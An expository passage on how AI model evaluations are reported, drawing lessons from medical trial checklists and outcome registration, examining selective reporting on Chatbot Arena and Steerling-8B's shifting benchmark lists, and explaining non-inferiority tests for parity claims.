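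These figures cover only what is in the database, and companies may have published more. A temperature that a company mentions on page 200 of a system card counts as missing if nobody has entered it. The same caution applies to another headline result, that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation, or three of 28 fields. Many of those fields come from a separate set of benchmark descriptions, which Ghosh and colleagues had matched to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark may have good documentation that the software has not found. The difference between missing and unfound settings hardly matters to a customer comparing two models, because settings that hard to find are of little use.

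The missing settings also make it hard to explain disagreements. In 181 cases, several organisations reported a result for the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% differed by that much. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of the differences may mean nothing, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings.

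### Do checklists change what people report?

The largest body of evidence concerns CONSORT. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25, and five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level.

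Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely than papers in other journals to explain how the researchers had kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, and 61% more likely to explain how they had chosen the number of patients. But there was no difference in how well the papers described the treatments.

None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random. Journals that endorse it may be stricter in other ways or attract more careful authors, and Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot prove cause and effect. Four of the five people who wrote the review disclosed that they had also worked on CONSORT, three of them as its leaders.

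Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, ran the experiment that the CONSORT evidence lacks. Their trial, IICARus, tested the ARRIVE checklist for research on live animals, using 1,689 suitable manuscripts that PLOS ONE received between March and June 2015. The team randomly assigned about half to a group whose authors had to submit a completed checklist giving the page where they addressed each item. The other half went through the usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the experiment.

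The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors scored each paper on 38 items without knowing its group. No paper met them all. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one item improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. The request also added about three days to papers' time in the editorial office.

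The team may have missed smaller benefits because it had planned for only enough papers to detect large changes. The share of papers that reported whether researchers had assigned animals randomly rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, but this came from an unplanned analysis without a significance test. Even so, the result is poor given that 301 of the 332 authors in the checklist group completed the form.

This is probably because nobody at the journal compared the forms with the papers. Hair and colleagues point to ten Nature journals that made a different checklist compulsory when authors revised their papers. Reporting in those journals improved significantly compared with other journals, though the participating journals were not chosen at random. Hair and colleagues also cite evidence that reporting improves when peer reviewers check it against the guideline.

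Checklists are now common at machine learning conferences too, according to McCaslin and colleagues. They call the one introduced in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading conference, perhaps the most successful. This shows that organisers ask for checklists, but IICARus gives reason not to assume that papers have become more complete as a result.

The problem is worse for AI companies, since no editor can send a system card back. STREAM relies on outsiders to score reports after publication. Evaluation Cards relies on public embarrassment, displaying on each model's page the share of its results that have full documentation. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, advises companies to treat a low share as a backlog of documentation to complete, but it is too early to know whether they will.

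The length of a checklist also matters. Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a few important items, partly because their assessors often disagreed about the others. In *EvalCards*, a separate project despite the name, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a single table listing the ability tested, the benchmark, the scoring method and the prompting. The table would appear wherever people download or buy the model. They argue that developers under time pressure will not write long documents and that most customers will not read them. McCaslin and colleagues worry more about box-ticking, which vague questions make easy. They therefore ask whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, instead of asking questions like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" A short list of precise questions would address both concerns.

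### The items any model claim needs

CONSORT, STREAM and the guidance for AI evaluators overlap a good deal, and each of the following seven items appears in most of them in some form. The items apply to claims about interpretability and steering as well as to benchmark scores. Some correspond to parts of a testable claim, but a report has to cover them in more detail.

- Version: how the model tested, with its safeguards, differs from the one that customers get.
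- Outcomes: every measure the company used, how it calculated each one, and which one the claim rests on.
- Comparator: which version of the rival the score belongs to, and whether the company ran that test itself or copied the result.
- Number of test items and runs: how many questions, prompts or passages there were, how the company chose them, and how often it repeated the whole test.
- Uncertainty: a range for each result, and for each difference that the claim depends on.
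- Elicitation: prompts, tools, sampling settings, computing limits and testing software. For a steering claim, this includes how strongly the testers changed the internal variables.
- Deviations: anything the company did differently from its plan, from the benchmark's usual rules or from its own earlier reports.

Government evaluators recommend much the same. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should disclose their ties to the developer. An international network of government AI institutes has agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, including its elicitation, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network's guidance on automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover attempts to break safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the added problems of testing agents.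 Claims about either need further checklist items, such as the tools an agent could use and the closed environment in which it ran.

The checklist should require developers to state the version of each model they compare against, because companies update models after release. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI reports scores for the latest versions of earlier models and warns that these may differ from the scores it published at launch. Without that warning, a reader who found two different scores for the same model might think one was an error.

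The numbers of items and runs limit how precise a score can be. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 is not clearly better. If the first model got the same percentage on 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 81% to 85%.

When both models answer the same questions, a paired test is more informative than two separate intervals. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With scores of 83 and 87, the most uneven split possible is four questions to none. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so a four-point lead on 100 questions cannot reach the usual 5% significance level.

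OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card uses a test of this kind to compare the model's handling of harmful requests with that of GPT-5.3 Instant. It marks two drops as significant, from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but that drop is not marked. One possible reason is that OpenAI had fewer test prompts about hate. Readers need the number of prompts in each category to know whether the lack of a mark is reassuring or just reflects a small test.

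The same card is a good example of reporting deviations. OpenAI explains that it merged two earlier categories, hate and harassment, and renamed "violence" as "gore". Readers can check this because the earlier cards are public, but they have nothing to compare the report with if a company drops a test it planned but never announced. Ghosh and colleagues' format has a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

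## Fixing the measures in advance and detecting changes

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores if it runs twenty benchmarks and reports only the seven on which its model did best. The average of those seven makes the model look better than it is. Medical researchers address this problem by registering the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, dated record before a trial starts. Anyone can later compare that record with the published paper.

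### Why the best result is too good

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all equally good. It tests each one and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the version's true ability plus some luck, and the highest score usually belongs to a lucky version. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in one score. If luck follows a bell curve and each version's luck is independent, the expected highest score among *n* versions is

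$$E[\text{highest}] = \mu + c_n \times SE, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here μ is the true ability, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The integral covers the case where one version scores x and the other *n* − 1 score lower. The factor *n* accounts for the fact that any version can have the highest score.

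| Versions tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Reporting only the best score from ten versions of a model inflates the result by about 1.5 standard errors. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where every version's true score is 70%, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points, so the company can expect to publish about 72.2%. With only 100 questions, it can expect to publish about 77%. The inflation is smaller if all ten versions answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores.

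Companies have good reasons to test several versions of a model. If the versions really differ, the winner is probably both better and luckier than the others. But its score is still too high on average, so a fresh test would usually give a lower one.

Choosing among outcomes works the same way. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers then present that outcome as the one the trial was about, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5%.

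A company's choice of benchmarks can mislead even when luck plays no part. A model may be good at general knowledge and bad at programming. If the company leaves out the programming tests, the average score will overstate the model's overall ability, and adding questions or runs will make that average more precise without correcting the bias.

### COMPare's check of 67 trials

COMPare, a University of Oxford project, tested whether leading medical journals hold researchers to their plans. The project's paper, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), covers all 67 trials that five journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five were listed as endorsers of the CONSORT reporting guidelines.

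For each trial, a team member looked for a protocol (the full written plan) dated before the trial began. If no protocol was public, they used the trial's registry entry from before the start. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and for any unplanned ones. A second person checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Following CONSORT, the team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

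The team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, but reported only 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

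| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The *BMJ*'s 25% is one outcome out of four, too few to mean much. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but refused every letter. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter about a paper, and took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The *BMJ* issued the only formal correction of outcomes among the 58 trials.

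These journals were not unusually bad. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review of 27 earlier studies that compared planned with reported outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. COMPare's closest figure is lower, with 19% of trials leaving at least one primary outcome entirely unreported.

The review also has evidence on whether the switching biased the results, which COMPare did not measure. In the eight studies that looked at statistical significance, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they often could not see all the outcomes that researchers had measured.

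### The editors' objections

The editors had several objections to the letters. Some would apply equally well to AI companies.

*Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor measures and that the plan is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agree that researchers may change outcomes. CONSORT only calls for researchers to list the changes in the paper and give reasons.

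Editors also called the registries outdated or vague. *Annals* preferred protocols, but none of its five trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began. Goldacre and colleagues had used registry entries only when they could find no such protocol, and they point out that a registry entry and a protocol from the same date should agree. For one trial they found three different sets of planned outcomes from about the same time, which would let a researcher follow whichever set fits the results.

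*JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to print every outcome. This is hard to believe, because the average paper included more than five unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this can take up to seven hours.

*Annals* had a stronger argument when it said it had checked the papers and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. Goldacre and colleagues concede that most misreporting probably doesn't reverse a finding, but they reply that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless changes and that a journal that tolerates those will also let harmful ones through. This is reasonable, but it means that "58 of 67 trials" is the number of trials that broke the reporting rules, not the number that reached wrong conclusions.

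Some editors disputed COMPare's counts. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues say the editors were wrong on all six, and in one case had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. COMPare is judging its own dispute, but it published its coding sheets and the correspondence, so others can check. It acknowledges two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

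Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed the researchers' replies in a companion paper, also published in 2019 under the name *COMPare*. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, but only eight clearly admitted a specific discrepancy. One team objected that COMPare had inflated the totals by counting each time point as a separate outcome. This method does inflate the totals, but a researcher who measures depression at six time points also has six chances to find a good result.

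Another team argued that it had put its choice of outcomes on record before it locked the data and learned which patients had received which treatment. That is too late under CONSORT, which counts any change made after the trial starts. An AI company could make the same argument about a list of benchmarks it drew up while its model was training, so a registration scheme needs an exact deadline for the list.

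COMPare changed its own plan too. It added two outcomes at the end of the study and declared both in the paper.

### What registration achieves

Registration was already legally required for many trials in 2015. It clearly did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it let outsiders catch them, which was its main achievement.

Some evidence suggests that fixing the measures in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000, when researchers began registering these trials publicly, only 2 of 25 did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without a registered primary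 outcome, researchers could have presented many of those trials as successes.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and other rules for trials changed.

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called the registered report. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data, so neither they nor the editors can select for a good result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. Even so, a 96% success rate is implausible for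 any field that tests uncertain ideas.

Preregistration is weaker without a journal's commitment. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One other study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned the number of participants, the reasons for excluding people or the statistical analysis. A reader who trusted the badge without opening the plan would have missed them.

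Machine learning researchers have proposed similar schemes. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop reviewed papers before their authors ran the experiments. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed questions for NLP researchers to answer in advance and argued for registered reports. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a short template and tested it with machine learning researchers. These proposals are for research papers, where a journal or conference can ask to see the plan. For companies, Reed and colleagues suggest the narrower step of publicly preregistering examples of test results that would mean a model is substantially riskier than expected.

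### Steerling-8B's two lists of tests

COMPare's method needs a plan to compare with the report. Guide Labs does not appear to have registered a plan for Steerling-8B, but it used different lists of benchmarks in different parts of the technical report, and an outsider can compare those lists.

During the main training run, the team tracked five tests. Later it used seven to show what the extra training on code and mathematics had achieved. It then compared the finished base model with its rivals on another seven.

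| Test | What it covers | Score | Tracked in training | Before and after extra training | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 46.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 52.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Completing descriptions of events | 70.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 64.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
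| GSM8K | School mathematics | 44.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| HumanEval | Programming | 8.5 | No | Yes | No |
| MBPP | Programming | 11.0 | No | Yes | No |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 75.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 8.0 | No | No | Yes |
| **Average** | | | | **42.4** | **51.6** |

Both averages are for the same model, Steerling-8B. The second is 9.2 points higher because the team replaced HumanEval and MBPP with PIQA and MATH. MATH is as hard for the model as the programming tests, so nearly all of the increase comes from replacing MBPP with PIQA. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, while guessing at a programming task gives almost nothing. The average over all nine tests is 42.3.

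If Guide Labs had registered the first list, the change would count as two missing outcomes and two undeclared additions under COMPare's rules. Guide Labs gives no reason for the change when it presents the comparison.

The change could be innocent. The team used the first list to check whether extra training had fixed specific weaknesses, including programming. It had already tracked PIQA throughout the main run, and five of the six rivals beat Steerling-8B on that test, so it wasn't an especially flattering choice. The team also reported the programming scores in the same chapter as the comparison and explained that the main training data contained little code.

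The team took its rivals' scores from other companies' reports instead of running the tests itself, so its choice of tests may also have been limited by what those reports included. That could explain why it dropped two tests, but it explains the two it added less well. For one rival, OLMo 2, PIQA and MATH are the only scores the team had to take from a later model's report.

A higher average does not by itself give Steerling-8B an advantage, since its rivals took the same seven tests. Changing the tests helped Steerling-8B only if it trails its rivals by more on the dropped tests than on the added ones. The comparison has no programming scores for the rivals, so outcome switching is not proven. However, the team left its model's weakest practical skill out of the comparison it used to claim that the model is competitive, and did not explain why.

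### Do AI developers report selectively?

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score each model, and companies have often quoted their rank in announcements. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the score of the one they chose. Among the private variants tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

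To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company could have published only the higher score. In a second trial, they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality.

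If Meta's 27 variants were identical, the best would score about 22 points too high by the calculation above, since a margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but they describe them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the simulated scores. Its own simulation found negligible differences even among 50 identical variants.

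The two sides are partly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues model variants that differ in true skill, so some of the gain comes from picking a better model. If the variants were identical, the whole gain would come from luck and would shrink as votes accumulate. Nobody outside the companies and the website can tell how much of any gain for Meta came from luck, because the scores of the private variants are not public.

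LMArena, the website's operator, said that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, so companies cannot just report the highest number they saw. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that a company can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the resulting bias soon vanishes as new votes come in. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

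Fresh votes, like a retest, are a good way to correct for luck. But a company that tests exactly ten variants doesn't get the label, and readers still don't learn how the other variants scored. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena also has an interest in defending its product.

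Evidence from a wider range of benchmarks is more reassuring. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To look for signs of gaming, they sorted recent benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and those that none had used. If developers trained for the tests they report, or reported only their successes, models should look more able on the first group.

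They did, but only by 0.12 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about a fifth of a year's progress (they put it at a sixth). To test whether chance could explain it, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. They conclude that no statistically significant evidence shows developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

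This counts against the idea that published scores are generally grossly inflated, but it is a weak test of selective reporting. If one company publishes a score on a benchmark and seven others leave it out because they did badly, the benchmark still counts as "reported" for all eight. Many of the scores also came from Epoch AI, the research group that led the work, or from other outsiders, and a developer cannot hide a result that someone else publishes. The final comparison used only about 19 benchmarks, so it could have missed a modest effect. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of its authors work there.

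The two findings are compatible. Some companies could choose which results to publish on one influential leaderboard, and did, while the average benchmark shows no large distortion. Readers can't tell from either finding whether a particular announcement leaves out a bad result. Ghosh and colleagues found that hardly any published score can be compared with one from another party, so outsiders can rarely find out.

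A model's ranking can depend on the day it is tested. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models every day in the second half of August 2026, and the scores varied enough that the top three models often swapped places. A company that tests a model on five days and publishes only the best day's result is therefore selecting its result, as it would be if it tested five models and published only the best.

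### A registration for a model release

A workable scheme for AI would need the company to list its tests in a dated entry in an archive it does not control, such as the Open Science Framework, where psychologists already register studies. The company would file the entry before running those tests on any version it might release. It would not have to file before training, when it can hardly know what the model will be good at.

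Guide Labs could have filed an entry like this for its benchmark claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The base model at the end of the extra training, whatever its scores |
| Main outcome | Plain average of nine named tests |
| Comparators | LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on the same testing software |
| Settings | Software version, prompts and scoring rule for each test |
| Runs | Three, on stated dates, with all results published |
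| The claim fails if | Steerling-8B's average is lower than either rival's |
| Versions tested | To be completed at release |

The entry needs one main outcome for each headline claim. Otherwise a company could register a hundred measures and build its announcement on whichever gave the best result. For a steering claim, the main outcome might be how often a judge finds the chosen topic in text generated at a fixed steering strength. For a safety claim, it might be the share of harmful requests the model answers, together with the share of harmless ones it refuses.

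The last field deals with the best-of-ten problem. If the company tried ten versions on the registered tests, readers need to know that. Better still, the company could choose the best version using one set of questions and publish that version's score on another.

A company could change the plan at any time by filing a dated amendment with a reason. When the announcement appears, the company would publish every registered result and label any measure it had added later. An outsider could then follow COMPare's method and list the registered outcomes, look for each one in the announcement or system card, and count the outcomes that are missing, altered or new. With a standard form, this should take much less than seven hours, and software could do much of it, but the studies with badges show that someone still has to do the check.

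### Secrecy and constant iteration

Companies will not want a public entry to reveal to competitors what they are about to release, but they can seal the entry. The company publishes only a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single word would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. The company should add some random characters to the document before hashing it, or a rival could guess likely entries and check whether their hashes match. On release day it publishes the document, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed.

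A company could exploit sealing by submitting twenty plans and opening only the one that fits its results. The archive therefore has to number each company's entries publicly, and the company has to open all of them by a fixed date, including those for models it abandoned. For safety tests that are too dangerous to publish even then, an independent body could hold the full plan and confirm whether the company followed it.

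Unlike a public plan, a sealed one gives outsiders no chance to point out a bad measure before the tests are run.

The other objection is that AI development has no clear starting point. Companies change a model until shortly before release, so a plan written a month earlier may describe a version that no longer exists. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio a new version of GPT-6.2 Astra during the three weeks between first access and release. But the plan can give a rule for choosing the version to test instead of naming the final one, and if the model changes after the tests, the company can file an amendment and rerun them. Engineers can still test a model as often as they like while they are building it.

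Unlike a doctor registering a new trial, a company has often seen how earlier versions of its model did on the same benchmarks by the time it writes its plan. Guide Labs ran its five tests after every 50 billion tokens of training, so it would have known which ones to favour. Companies could reduce this problem by using new questions for the final test, but those are expensive and make comparisons with older models difficult.

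A rule that is easier to follow is to make the tests from a company's last release the default for its next one. The company could still drop a benchmark that had become too easy or turned out to contain errors, but it would have to say so. A first release such as Steerling-8B has no earlier list, so the default could be every test the team used to judge its own progress. Under that rule, the two programming tests would have stayed in the comparison unless Guide Labs had given a reason for leaving them out.

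## Checking a claim of equal benchmark performance

A company that says its new model performs about as well as others is usually asking customers to accept slightly worse performance in exchange for another benefit, such as a lower price. The benefit Guide Labs offers is a model that people can inspect, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be "both interpretable and competitively performant". Testing such a claim means deciding how large a loss in performance is acceptable and then showing that the actual loss is smaller.

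### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a new model answers 31 of 50 questions correctly (62%) and its rival answers 35 (70%). The difference is not statistically significant, so the company might announce that the models are equal. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26.5 points worse to 10.5 points better, so the new model could be much worse than its rival. Using fewer questions widens this interval and makes it easier to find "no significant difference". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is expected when two methods are equal, but also when the test is too small to tell them apart.

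Large tests cause the opposite problem, because with enough questions even a trivial difference is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models did equally well in both languages. One analysis detected a difference for four of the models, but it was never more than 4.8 percentage points, well within the 10 points the paper allowed.

### The non-inferiority test

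Medical researchers run a non-inferiority trial when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than the standard one and only has to work nearly as well. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the method to prediction models and gives better interpretability as one reason to accept slightly worse predictions. Let *d* be the new model's score minus its rival's, and let Δ be the margin, the largest acceptable shortfall. The tester starts by assuming that the new model is unacceptably worse (H₀) and needs data to reject that in favour of H₁:

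$$H_0: d \le -\Delta \qquad \text{versus} \qquad H_1: d > -\Delta$$

In practice, the tester does four things:

1. Set Δ before seeing any results.
2. Give both models the same questions under the same conditions.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for *d*.
4. Accept the claim only if the whole interval lies above −Δ.

With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −4 to +1 supports the claim and one from −9 to −6 refutes it. An interval from −7 to −1 is inconclusive, so the tester would need to ask more questions. The 50-question example above is also inconclusive, so an honest company would announce that it doesn't know whether performance is equal.

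The order of the steps matters because a company that has seen its results can pick a margin that they satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of altering models' internal signals, compared two ways of estimating an effect and found that all five differences were within 7 points. A reviewer had suggested the 7-point margin after the main results were in, so the paper labelled the finding exploratory. A company can also leave the margin to the reader by reporting the smallest one that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did.

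Developers seldom do either. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a copy that needs less memory) works as well as the original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and five came with too little information to assess the numbers. Singh says the published evidence can't establish the claims, but does not say that any of them is false.

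### Steerling-8B against its rivals

Guide Labs gave no margin in February, and the June report's "within ~10%" describes a result the team already had. An outsider can still try a few margins to see which ones the scores support. The intervals below use the number of questions in each of the seven tests. They assume every developer used the full tests, and they treat the models' results as independent.

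| Rival | Rival's average | Steerling-8B's difference | 95% interval | Non-inferior at 2 points? | At 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | +3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | +2.4 | 1.4 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | −8.4 | −9.4 to −7.3 | No | Yes |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | −8.8 | −9.8 to −7.7 | No | Yes |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | −10.1 | −11.2 to −9.1 | No | Unclear |
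| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | −15.7 | −16.7 to −14.6 | No | No |

On these figures, Steerling-8B beats the two oldest models in the comparison and is clearly worse than the other four. A margin of 5 points would give the same results as a margin of 2. A margin of 10 would count two of those four as equal to Steerling-8B, but that is far too generous, because LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, successive generations from the same company, are only 11.9 points apart.

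The six rivals average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores 51.6, which is 11% lower. That is close to the "~10%" that Madsen and colleagues report, but only because LLaMA2 and DeepSeek lower the rivals' average. Steerling-8B is 17% below the average of the four stronger models and 23% below OLMo 2. Comparing Steerling-8B with one rival at a time avoids this problem.

Averaging over tests also hides Steerling-8B's large weakness in general knowledge. On MMLU, which tests this, it scores 46.4, while the four stronger comparison models score between 63.7 and 65.9. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25. Steerling-8B is about 21 points above guessing and the others are about 40 above, so a customer who needs broad knowledge would not consider it competitive.

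### Which differences are noise

ARC-Challenge, the school science test, has 1,172 questions. For Steerling-8B's score of 52.3%, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.523 \times 0.477}{1172}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Both models' scores contain such an error, so the standard error of their difference is about 2.1 points. Differences smaller than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. LLaMA3 (53.1) and Gemma (53.2) are therefore indistinguishable from Steerling-8B on this test. Steerling-8B's lead over DeepSeek (48.1) is right at that threshold, and its leads over LLaMA2 (46.3) and LLaDA (45.9) are probably real.

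With each model's answer to each question, an outsider could run a paired comparison, which is more precise. If the models disagree on a share *p_d* of the questions (one right, the other wrong), the standard error becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - d^2}{n}}$$

If Steerling-8B and LLaMA3 disagreed on 30% of the ARC questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.6 points instead of 2.1. Readers can't calculate the actual standard error from the averages that companies publish, because averages don't show how often the models disagreed.

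The same quantity determines how many questions a parity claim needs. Singh gives a formula for an equivalence test, which also checks that the new model is not better by more than the margin. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal models are within Δ of each other, the tester needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With 30% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the check requires about 4,600 questions, four times as many as in ARC-Challenge. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula gives a minimum, because the check requires more questions if the models differ slightly.

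Two models can also have nearly the same score and still behave differently. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics questions, and their scores differed by 0.58 points. But on 9.1% of the questions only the first version was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. A customer who switched versions would get a right answer in place of a wrong one, or the reverse, on more than a sixth of the questions.

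### One test in two formats

The largest gap on ARC-Challenge is between Steerling-8B's 52.3 and OLMo 2's 79.8, and most of it probably comes from how the questions were presented. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two formats for multiple-choice questions. In the older format, the model sees only the question, and the software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. In the newer format, the model sees all the answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for LLaMA3 8B, which ranged from 60.2 in the older format to 78.6 in the newer one. Their own test in the newer format gave 79.3.

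OLMo 2's score comes from the newer format. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) compares OLMo 2, which scored 79.8, with Llama 3.1 8B, an update of LLaMA3 that scored 79.5. In the Steerling-8B comparison, LLaMA3 has only 53.1. If OLMo 2 also matched LLaMA3 in the older format, its average would drop from 67.3 to about 63.5, and its lead over Steerling-8B would shrink from 16 points to 12. Steerling-8B would then be 9.7% below the six rivals' average instead of 10.7%, so whether it is "within 10%" depends on which format of this one test is used for OLMo 2.

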